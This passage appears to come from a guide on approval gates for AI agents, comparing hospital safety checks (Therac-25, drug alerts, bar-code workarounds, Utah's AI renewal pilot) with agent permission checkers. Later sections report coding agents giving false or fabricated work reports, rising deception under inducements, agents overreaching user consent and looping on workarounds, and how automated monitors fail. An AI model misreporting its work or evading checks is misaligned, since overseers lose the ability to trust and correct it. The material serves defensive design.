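AP2 is still at an early stage. Google released version 0.2 on 28 April 2026, adding payments that an agent makes while the user is away, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* announced the protocol's transfer to the alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. Two of the alliance's working groups will continue the specification. On 28 July 2026, Lumar, a company that assesses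 how ready websites are for agents, rated adoption as "early pilots". It listed many partners but could not verify any production use by an outside company. A shop that accepts orders from agents today therefore cannot count on receiving a mandate and has to decide how to handle orders without one.

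## How do hospitals guarantee checks before treatment?

A hospital cannot take back a dose of radiation or an injected drug the way a bank can sometimes recover a mistaken payment, so hospitals require checks before many treatments. For decades, researchers have observed how doctors and nurses work with these checks. Staff often have good reasons to bypass a check, because a patient may need help before anyone can complete it.

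### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, some of them fatal. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed the causes from lawsuits and government files.

The machine treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons. For deeper tumours, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target to produce X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. Before the beam came on, something had to ensure that the beam and turntable were set for the same treatment.

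On an earlier model, the Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks did this. AECL decided not to duplicate all of them on the Therac-25 and relied more on software. In two accidents in Tyler, Texas, the software failed as follows:

1. The operator entered X-rays by mistake and moved to the bottom of the form.
2. The software started setting the machine's magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds.
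3. The operator went back, changed the entry to electrons and returned to the bottom of the form within those eight seconds.
4. One part of the software moved the turntable to the position for electrons. The part that set the beam missed the change and kept the X-ray settings.

The software apparently had no check that compared the two. When AECL reproduced the fault, it measured about 25,000 rads at the centre of the beam, compared with around 200 in a normal treatment.

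The Therac-20 had the same bug. At the University of Chicago, new students kept blowing its fuses, and the centre's physicist eventually traced this to the unusual ways they edited the form. The bug was only a nuisance there because the protective circuits kept the beam from turning on.

AECL's safety analysis of the Therac-25 left out programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justifying the figure.

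The machine stopped during the first Tyler accident and displayed "Malfunction 54", but it handled the fault as a pause, which the operator could end by pressing one key. She pressed it, and the patient received a second dose. AECL later planned to turn such pauses into full suspensions and to add a circuit that would shut off the beam without relying on the software.

As a temporary fix, AECL had told hospitals to remove the cap from the "cursor up" key and tape its contacts open. This blocked one way of triggering one bug. In January 1987 a different software fault caused another overdose, in Yakima, Washington. Leveson and Turner conclude that fixing each flaw as it appeared did not make the machine safe, because complex software always has another bug.

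For an AI agent, the equivalent of the Therac-20's circuits is a gate that still works when the agent's program fails. A check inside that program can fail along with it. Hardware backups may not be independent either. In the 30-year retrospective *The Therac-25*, Leveson observes that software often controls the ones that remain.

### Alerts that block a prescription

Prescribing software has *soft stops* and *hard stops*, which work like the soft and hard blocks in Citigroup's trading software. Some hard stops let the user continue after a significant further step, such as consulting a pharmacist, according to *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*.

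Hospitals use the term "hard stop" loosely. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* applies it to any alert that a prescriber must answer before continuing. Some record systems in that study asked prescribers whether they were complying with the state's opioid law and had them tick yes or no. The tick box resembles an `approved: true` field that an agent fills in itself, because the person being checked supplies the evidence. One administrator described a stricter system that prevented doctors from prescribing more than the limit.

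The best-known test of a strict alert concerned warfarin, a blood thinner, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The two drugs can cause dangerous bleeding when taken together. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) describes a randomized trial of 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia. One group received an alert that blocked the combination, with narrow exceptions, while the other worked under the hospitals' usual checks.

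The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

| Group | Cases | Clinician did not reorder the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly hard stop | 194 | 111 (57.2%) |
| Usual checks | 148 | 20 (13.5%) |

The alert worked much better than usual practice, but the researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed immediately. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin.

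The trial's main result measures drug orders rather than bleeding, so it cannot show whether the alert prevented more harm than it caused. It is more useful as evidence that a rule that is right for most patients can endanger a few. A hospital that wants to block this combination needs a quick way for a qualified person to release the drug.

*Efficacy and Unintended Consequences of Hard-Stop Alerts in Electronic Health Record Systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 32 studies. It counted an alert as a hard stop only if it blocked the action completely or required someone else to override it. Of the studies that measured patients' health, 79% found an improvement, and 88% found an improvement in how staff delivered care. Hard stops did better than soft stops in three of the four studies that compared them.

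However, eleven studies reported unintended consequences, including delays and staff avoiding the blocked workflow. The studies that reported good user experiences had involved those users heavily in the design.

A later review, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, covered prescribing alerts of all kinds. Almost all of its studies reported better prescribing, and most of those that measured patients' health also found a benefit. In one exception, surgical infections rose after the introduction of an alert meant to shorten the use of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery. A hard stop would have enforced the shorter use more consistently, which might have led to even more infections.

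Some hospitals use a check between a soft stop and a hard stop. At Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, doctors have to enter a password to override certain drug-interaction alerts (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015, *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*). The password slows a person down and identifies who made the decision, but it would do little to restrain an agent that has the password and can enter it in milliseconds.

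### Scanning the patient and the drug

A correctly prescribed drug can still reach the wrong patient. In a bar-code system, the nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug's package, and the software compares both with the prescription.

In *Effect of Bar-Code Technology on the Safety of Medication Administration*, Poon, Keohane and colleagues (2010) observed 14,041 doses at one US hospital, on units with and without a bar-code system. The system also replaced handwritten copying of prescriptions with an electronic record.

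| Measure | Without bar codes | With bar codes |
|---|---|---|
| Doses with an error other than timing | 11.5% | 6.8% |
| Doses with a potentially harmful error other than timing | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Errors in copying prescriptions | 6.1% | None |

These reductions are large, but the study did not assign units at random, so other differences between the units may have contributed. Errors still occurred in nearly 7% of doses.

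Workarounds could help explain why bar-code systems still let errors through. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) identified 15 types of workaround and 31 causes across five hospitals. Nurses overrode the systems' alerts for 4.2% of patients and 10.3% of medications.

Many of the causes had nothing to do with carelessness:

| Source of the problem | Examples |
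|---|---|
| Equipment | Dead batteries, broken scanners, unreliable wireless connections |
| Drug packages | Torn or smudged bar codes, codes hidden under another label, drugs with no code |
| Wristbands | Missing, soaked or chewed bands |
| Workflow | Emergencies, interruptions, procedures that do not fit the order in which nurses work |

A recent review, *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, lists many of the same problems, including faulty wristbands, poor network connections and conflicts with clinical workflow, so hospitals have evidently had trouble fixing them.

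Some workarounds leave a record that looks correct. *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration*, the plan for a Dutch study, repeats two of Koppel's examples: nurses attached copies of patients' bar codes to computer carts, and carried several patients' already scanned drugs on one cart. If a nurse scans the copy on the cart, the software confirms that the drug matches the patient the code belongs to, but it cannot detect that a different patient is in the bed.

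The Dutch researchers later watched nurses give drugs in four hospitals. The odds of an error were about three times as high when the nurse used a workaround. A busy shift or a missing drug could lead to both workarounds and errors, so this does not prove that workarounds caused the extra errors.

Disciplining nurses for skipping scans would not fix the broken scanners and soaked wristbands that lead them to do it. Similarly, if a test server is often down, a team should expect its agents, and the people who run them, to look for ways to release software without the test. A hospital can also make it harder to scan a copy of the bar code instead of the patient's wristband, for example by printing spare labels in a different format that the scanner rejects.

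### The wrong drug at Vanderbilt

An override on a medicine cabinet contributed to a death at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee in December 2017. The federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services described the events in a 2018 inspection report.

A 75-year-old woman waiting for a scan was anxious about the enclosed space, so a doctor prescribed Versed, a sedative. The nurse went to an automated cabinet, which normally releases only drugs that a pharmacist has verified for the patient, and typed "VE". The search did not find Versed because the cabinet listed it by its generic name, midazolam.

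The nurse then used the override, which opened a much longer list of drugs, and typed "VE" again. The first match was vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. She took it out, injected it and left the patient, who died the next day.

The override exists for emergencies, when waiting for a pharmacist could be fatal. This was not an emergency, and a pharmacist had already completed the required check of the midazolam prescription. The nurse used the override only because she could not find the drug.

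She also missed several signs of the mistake. The vial's cap carried a paralysing-agent warning, and vecuronium is a powder that has to be mixed with liquid, whereas midazolam comes as a liquid. A bar-code scan could have caught the mismatch, but the radiology area where she gave the injection had no scanner.

A jury convicted the nurse of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult in March 2022, and a judge sentenced her to three years' probation. She had told the state's nursing board that staff used overrides every day, partly because of problems with a new record system. When overrides are routine, staff no longer stop and think before using them.

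The cabinet's override skipped the pharmacist's check and also widened the choice from the patient's own drugs to many others. These two changes don't have to go together. A cabinet could release urgent drugs immediately but keep paralysing agents off the override list outside operating rooms and intensive care. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US non-profit organisation, also recommended that cabinets require at least five letters for a search during an override, which would distinguish "Verse" from "vecur".

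An agent's override needs similar limits. Permission to skip the manager's approval for an urgent invoice should let the agent pay only that invoice, and only to its known supplier.

### Dose limits on infusion pumps

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a vein at a set rate. "Smart" pumps contain a *drug library*, in which the hospital sets limits for each drug and often for each type of ward. Suppose the normal rate for a drug is 20 units an hour, the soft limit is 30 and the hard limit is 60.

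| The nurse enters | What the pump does |
|---|---|
| 20 | Starts |
| 40 | Warns, and starts if the nurse confirms |
| 200 | Refuses until the nurse enters a lower rate |
| 20, but for the wrong patient | Starts |

Some patients need 40 units, so a doctor or nurse should be able to override the soft limit. Nobody on that ward should need 200, which is probably 20 with an extra zero, so the hard limit blocks that dose however certain the nurse is. This combination is better than the dismissible warnings on the Citigroup trader's basket, provided the hospital sets the hard limit low enough to catch serious mistakes.

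The pump applies a drug's limits only if the nurse selects that drug from the library, and many pumps also let the nurse enter a rate without naming a drug. In *A Controlled Trial of Smart Infusion Pumps to Improve Medication Safety in Critically Ill Patients*, Rothschild, Keohane and colleagues (2005) tested smart pumps with cardiac surgery patients and found that the safety software did not reduce serious errors. The rate was 2.03 per 100 patient-pump-days with the software off and 2.41 with it on, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Nurses had bypassed the library in about a quarter of infusions.

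That result is old, and hospitals have since changed their pumps and libraries. But *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a review of studies, still lists smart pumps among the technologies that nurses work around.

### Who signs when an agent prescribes?

In the United States, state and federal laws generally reserve prescribing for licensed professionals. A hospital can let an agent draft a prescription and have the record system hold it until a clinician signs. This enforces approval only if the agent's account can create drafts but not sign them.

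Controlled drugs, such as opioids, have a stricter check. The Drug Enforcement Administration requires prescribers to sign electronic prescriptions for them with two separate forms of authentication, such as a password and a physical token. An agent that has taken over a doctor's session still cannot sign without the doctor's token.

Tests in simulated hospitals suggest why a signature is worth keeping. In *MedAgentBench* (2025), Jiang, Black and colleagues gave agents 300 tasks in an artificial record system with 100 patient profiles. Half the tasks involved looking up information, and half involved taking an action, such as ordering a test. The best model at the time, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 85% of the lookups but only 54% of the actions. Current models are much stronger, so these rates are out of date. The test also did not measure whether an approval step would stop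 wrong orders.

### Utah's experiment with renewals

Utah has gone further and waived some of its prescribing rules so that the company Doctronic can use an AI system to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The service went live in January 2026.

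A renewal goes through these steps:

1. An outside identity service confirms who the patient is.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the AI checks the name, drug and dose.
3. Doctronic looks up the patient's prescriptions in Surescripts, a national pharmacy network.
4. The AI asks about matters such as side effects, allergies and other drugs.
5. If the AI finds a problem or cannot decide, it passes the case to a physician. Otherwise it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days.

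The identity check and pharmacy records provide evidence beyond what the patient types in, but the answers about side effects still depend on what the patient knows and chooses to disclose.

The AI is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled drug. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains how a physician's role changes over the pilot's three phases.

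| Phase | Physician's review | Can the review stop the prescription? |
|---|---|---|
| One | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Yes |
| Two | Soon after the AI issues the renewal | Not before it is issued |
| Three | A random sample | Not before it is issued |

Only phase one has an approval step. In the later phases, review can find a bad renewal and help improve the system, but the patient may already have the pills.

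Sources disagree about how much clinician review Utah's AI prescription renewal pilot involves. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an article in JAMA Health Forum, describes physician review for the first 250 patients. Medical Economics (2026) says the review covers the first 250 decisions in each class of drug. For phase two, the state's letter requires clinician review without mentioning a sample, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases.

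Even the stricter threshold would leave rare errors undetected. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous, the chance that 250 cases would include none is

0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78

So reviewers would probably see no dangerous renewals in that class before the AI started issuing renewals in it without prior approval. With no errors in 250 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence.

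### What the first five months found

The pilot is one of the few sources of data on such a system with real patients. In its first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the rest, the first physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one physician considered the renewal appropriate.

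The 97% agreement rate is generous. According to Fierce Healthcare, a second physician reviewed only the cases that the first had not approved, so the second review could raise the rate but never lower it. A stricter test would have a second physician review some of the approved renewals too. The reviewers also relied on the information the AI had gathered, so they might not notice if it had failed to ask a necessary question.

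The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases. Physicians agreed with 69% of these decisions and considered the rest too cautious. Doctronic can adjust the system to approve more of these renewals, but each adjustment could also let through others that the current version would stop. The earlier agreement rates would not apply to the adjusted version.

Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews, and the sample was small. The state has since started an independent evaluation. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it knew of no serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. An outside team that attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities. The office considered harm to typical users unlikely and noted that hard stops prevent unauthorised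 dispensing of controlled drugs.

Doctronic's application also cited a study of 500 urgent-care cases, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Both of the company's founders co-wrote the study. Planning urgent care is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another three months.

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot. It argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, since a patient may otherwise stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. It also complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The state refused, saying that a physician was already reviewing every renewal. That answers the safety objection only for phase one. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to push for safeguards that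 preserve physician oversight.

Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the federal Food and Drug Administration had signalled it did not plan to intervene. According to KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, some experts believe the system falls under that agency's authority, while Doctronic considers it part of medical practice, which states regulate.

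### A hard or soft requirement for medical records

Utah also had to decide whether to let the AI renew a prescription without seeing the patient's full medical record. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but a full record can also show failing kidneys, a new pregnancy or a doctor's decision to stop the drug.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compared three options. Under a hard requirement, Doctronic's AI could renew a prescription only after retrieving the record or after the patient agreed to a free video appointment. Under a soft requirement, Doctronic would have to recommend these steps, but a patient could decline and give a reason. The third option was to change nothing.

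The office recommended the soft requirement. It estimated that about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a hard requirement could exclude many of the people the service is meant to help. Missed medication also causes harm. Pharmacists and telehealth doctors already renew many prescriptions without a full record, and the pilot excludes drugs that need routine laboratory tests.

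But the office also relied on the physician's review of every renewal, and that review ends with phase one. The memorandum acknowledges that medical records matter most in long-term treatment, which is the pilot's whole purpose. The case for a soft requirement is therefore reasonable for now but much weaker for the later phases.

The same memorandum proposes stricter rules for certain drugs:

| Drug | Proposed rule |
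|---|---|
| Flecainide, for irregular heartbeat | Remove it from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting | Ask about bleeding before each refill, and send any warning sign to a physician; require current laboratory results, a physician visit at about 90 days and reviews twice a year |
| Chlorthalidone, for blood pressure | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at 90 days |
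| Short courses of steroids | Never let the AI renew them by itself |

The rules for blood tests and visits are in effect hard requirements, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that the list already excludes drugs that need such tests. They are easier to enforce than a question to the patient, because a program can check whether a laboratory result is on file. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that one drug was removed and the process for others was clarified.

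Utah announced three more pilots on 5 October 2026. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes what each system may do:

- August AI may renew existing prescriptions for stable adults. Licensed prescribers review each refill before it reaches the patient at first, and afterwards in later phases.
- Expect Fitness may assign diagnosis codes and draft pelvic floor exercise plans. Physical therapists review the plans in the initial phase.
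- Nolla Health may prescribe certain drugs for mild to moderate acne, under clinician oversight that also changes by phase.

The AI system in the acne pilot has a wider role than Doctronic's, which can only continue a treatment that a clinician has already chosen. The acne system also has to diagnose the patient and decide whether a drug is needed, so an agreement rate from renewals would be poor evidence for relaxing its approval step.

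## What can still go wrong when a step cannot be skipped?

A gate can guarantee that a physician signs every prescription or a manager approves every payment, but the approval does little good if the person hasn't read what they are approving. A gate also enforces a badly written rule as strictly as a good one, and it can delay an urgent payment.

### Approvals that catch almost nothing

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked its user for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Users approved 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless. Users did reject 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

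Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out how many dangerous commands people would catch. The testers did coding work in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a language model decides whether to block an action.

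| Who checked | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 143 (13.6%) | 910 |
| Auto mode | 937 (89.0%) | 116 |

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline known as *approval fatigue*.

The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than a finance manager with $48,000 at stake. Obviously dangerous commands are also the easiest for an automated check to recognise, and the published comparison does not show how often either side blocked harmless ones. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells Claude Code and published the trial in the post that announced auto mode as the new default. The same post promotes longer unattended runs and reports that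 auto mode users on business plans produce about 25% more pull requests. An independent trial might find a smaller gap, but its results would have to be enormously different to make the human reviewers look reliable.

The company's evidence from real work is weaker. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so other differences between the two groups could explain part of the gap.

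The best remedy is to ask people for approval less often and measure whether they catch errors. The invoice company could copy the trial's method by occasionally putting a false invoice in the manager's queue and blocking the payment whatever she answers. If she approves most of the false invoices, the approval step provides little protection. The test could also expose a misunderstanding that several approvers share, like the one behind the Revlon payment.

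### How independent is an automated checker?

In auto mode, the agent and its checker are both Claude models. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the company tries to keep the checker's judgement independent of the agent's. The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent therefore can't talk the checker into approving something, and instructions planted in a file don't reach the checker. When the company included the withheld text, the checker did worse on actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

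The checker works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons about whatever the first flags.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions, wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that overreached, missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, "clean up the PR" does not authorise an agent to overwrite a branch's history. With a bound approval, the checker does not have to guess what the user consented to. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic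 did, partly because some file edits never reached the checker.

Adding more checkers helps less than it seems to, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. If *k* checkers are about equally accurate and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, they provide roughly as much information as this many independent ones:

*k*_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

The more correlated ten checkers are, the fewer independent checkers they are worth, from ten with no correlation down to one with perfect correlation. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten models, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent checkers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes them worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas nine independent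 checkers would be expected to do so on fewer than one.

Using a different kind of checker may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialised decision models still made correlated errors. According to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models used as judges overrate weaker models, especially those from the same provider or family.

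Checkers can also fail together because they read the same text. In *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), a search tool reported 20 documents from 1920 but omitted an important disclosure about its results. A model given only this output accepted the agent's answer as supported. When the verifiers received the full disclosures, they reversed most of their judgements. This experiment supports giving a second agent different evidence from the first.

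### Reports of checks that never happened

A gate might also rely on the agent's own report that the tests passed. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the record of what the agents did. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%).

Only a minority of agents' false claims seem to be outright inventions. Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a developer challenged them. 69% overstated what the work had achieved, 6% misreported the result of a check and 4% misreported an action. One agent passed 225 tests, pushed its change to the wrong branch and reported "Done". Another announced that a fix was live and healthy, but the health check had been run on an older version. A gate that compares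 hashes, as in-toto does, would reject that check as evidence for the new version.

Other agents skip the check altogether. *Soei* (2026), a study of agents in day-to-day use, found no independent check after the last edit in about a quarter of the episodes in which an agent changed code. Of the to-do items that agents marked complete after an edit, 58% had no verification in between. By contrast, in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), the two agents whose tool calls could be analysed ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps. How often agents skip this check depends on the agent and the task.

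Agents also fabricate claims. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a research agent that reported cataloguing 30 items from one text and 14 from another as a "robustness check", although its code contained no such catalogue. An automated grader that didn't compare the report with the code gave the report full marks. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) describes a simulated market in which agents made 137 false claims about payments. They could have checked every claim against a ledger, and in 73% of cases the agent had read the ledger within the previous simulated day.

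Accepting an agent's word that it completed a step may encourage false reports. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on pairs of tasks that differed only in whether they included an inducement to deceive: pressure, a reward, conflicting goals, or an opportunity, such as a system that accepts the agent's own review status. In tasks where agents had to report tool results, adding an inducement raised GPT 5.6-Sol's rate of deception from 2.2% to 36.8% and Claude Opus 5's from 9.3% to 36.0%. The tasks were artificial, and because these rates combine all four inducements, they cannot show how much accepting the agent's word contributed.

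The problem may persist as agents improve. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 16,118 episodes from real sessions in which a developer objected to an agent's work. These episodes became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, but the share involving inaccurate reports grew. That share averaged 23% over the whole dataset.

All these rates depend on who judges the reports. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, a language model found support in the log for 66 of 99 agent claims, while human coding found support for only 36 of them. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) points out that most evidence of unreliable reports comes from expert reviewers or a single AI judge.

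By comparing each claim with the records, Yang and colleagues' detector caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, while the same model caught 60% when simply asked to find any. The detector is useful for claims that no other system can confirm, but for a required test, the gate should ignore the agent's report and read the test server's signed record.

### Errors in writing the rule

A checker that works correctly and has good evidence can still enforce the wrong rule. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that FORGE permits whatever its written policy permits and cannot fill in a condition that the policy's author left out.

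Suppose the invoice company's handbook requires staff to "confirm new bank details by phone before paying". Someone translates this into a rule in FORGE's style:

```
Deny(a) :- Pays(a, s), NewSupplier(s), not PhoneCheck(s).
```

The rule blocks a payment to a new supplier until someone has made the call. But a fraudster is more likely to impersonate an existing supplier and send new bank details. The rule doesn't cover that case, so the gate would release the money and its records would show full compliance.

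Vague wording makes such mistakes more likely. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), which describes a system for turning policy documents into machine-readable rules, warns that ambiguous or context-dependent language can produce incomplete or incorrect rules. Some instructions can hardly be turned into rules at all. *interwhen* (2026) gives the example "respond as soon as possible", which has no definite point at which a program could declare a violation.

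One remedy is to translate each rule back into ordinary language and compare it with the original sentence. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) tested this on 714 sentences that a language model had turned into 1,148 access rules. The method and some automatic rule checks sent 75 sentences to a person, and these contained 26 of the 31 real errors. In a separate test with planted errors, the method caught 109 of 120 rules that covered more than their sentence allowed, such as a whole patient record instead of one item in it.

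In the invoice case, the reverse translation would read "confirm by phone before paying a new supplier". A finance manager who can't read Datalog could notice that this leaves out existing suppliers with new details. But the check missed five of the 31 errors, so a company should read in full the few rules that protect large payments.

Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every requirement in the policy has a rule (*coverage*) and that every rule is based on a requirement (*faithfulness*). Mathematical proofs can help with only part of this. In *interwhen*, a model writes checking programs with proofs that they match a formal specification, but a person still has to confirm that the specification matches the written policy.

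### Rules that see only the last action

A correctly translated rule can also fail because the gate lacks the necessary facts. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 100 pairs of office workflows. Both workflows in a pair end with the same action, but only one breaks company policy. In one pair, the agent makes an identical final call to publish a promotional update to a product page, but only one workflow has the required approval.

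A language model given only the final action and the policies detected 9% of the violations. When the same model also received the earlier steps and the relevant company records, and had to work out the current state of the workflow first, it detected 96% and wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless twins. The other models tested as auditors showed a similar gap, although one wrongly flagged 18%.

Existing safeguards left many of these violations in place:

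| Safeguard | Violations that remained |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules on each step | 100% |
| Fixed rules on the whole history | 92% |
| A language model acting as judge | 67% |
| GuardAgent, which reasons about the history | 39% |

The second row suggests that a safeguard with access to the history still has to work out what that history means for this action, such as whether the approval exists.

Cong and colleagues acknowledge that the 9% partly reflects their design, because they wrote the cases so that the final action would look harmless. It does not mean that ordinary gates miss 91% of violations. They also applied the method to saved records of four weeks of work by a real marketing agent. Only 8% of outcomes broke policy, but by their measure of remaining risk, 61% would have if the agent's proposed actions had gone ahead in that state. Because they ran this audit after the work was done,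 it did not test whether the method could protect a live system.

These results are compatible with Anthropic's finding that its checker did better with less text. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations and raw tool output, while Cong and colleagues added facts such as approval records and recipients' details. A gate benefits from those facts, preferably from records that the agent can't edit. If the gate only needs to check whether an approval exists for a payment, it can use an ordinary database lookup instead of a language model.

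### Open or closed when the checker fails

A gate can also stop work for reasons unrelated to it. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) reports a fault, discovered after its experiment, in the software that ran the tests. The software called every test without the inputs some of them needed, so 282 tests failed on every program, including the correct reference version, and the experiment's release gate counted them as failures. A team can find such faults early by regularly running a known good case through the gate as well as a known bad one.

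When a checking service is down, a gate can *fail closed* and block the action, which is the fail-safe default, or *fail open* and allow it. Failing closed is right for supplier payments, because a late payment usually costs less than a stolen one. Failing open makes more sense for a spelling check on internal notes. A company that runs both checks therefore needs a separate setting for each.

An agent that is repeatedly blocked needs a way to escalate or stop. Claude Code's auto mode explains each refusal to the agent, as FORGE does. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode asks the user what to do. If the agent is running unattended, the program ends the run instead. This prevents the agent from trying workarounds indefinitely, but it leaves the task unfinished.

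### An override for emergencies

Sometimes waiting does more harm than the gate prevents, as it did for four patients in the Strom trial and for concertgoers while a permit gate kept Meiklejohn from making a quick repair. Suppose the invoice company will lose power at 5 p.m. unless it pays its electricity supplier, and the finance manager is on a flight. An *emergency override* could let the payment through without her approval.

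| Part of the override | In this case | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Separate credential | A director on call holds a physical key that no agent can reach | An agent granting its own exception |
| Narrow scope | One payment, for the invoiced amount, to the account on file | A false emergency that sends money to a new account |
| Time limit | The permission expires after 30 minutes | A forgotten exception that stays open |
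| Immediate alert | The finance manager and an auditor receive a message | Secret use |
| Later review | Someone other than the director examines the case the next working day | Use for convenience |

The override should replace only the missing approval, so the bank check, the order match and the protection against paying twice should still run. The override must not depend on the approval service, because an outage of that service is one of the most likely reasons for needing it. An agent may ask the director to use the override, but the agent's claim of urgency isn't evidence of an emergency.

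Overrides easily become routine, as the one on Vanderbilt's medicine cabinet apparently did. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have turned on a mode that bypasses permission prompts or turned off prompts for terminal commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode. These figures show how readily people bypass a gate that interrupts them often when there is an easy way to do so. A well-designed override might perform differently, since these are convenience settings without the protections in the table.

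Anyone reviewing an override later should therefore examine the gate as much as the person who bypassed it. If the director uses the override every time the finance manager travels, the company needs a second approver.

### Six hundred actions a day

Suppose the company's agents propose 600 actions a day and a person spends two minutes reviewing each. That makes 20 hours of review a day. If a reviewer can concentrate for five hours a day, the company would need four reviewers, each handling 150 requests. In Anthropic's trial, people were missing about 95% of dangerous commands after 50 prompts.

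Sorting the actions changes the sum. If group *i* contains *n*ᵢ actions, a person reviews a fraction *f*ᵢ of them, and each review takes *t*ᵢ minutes, the daily total is

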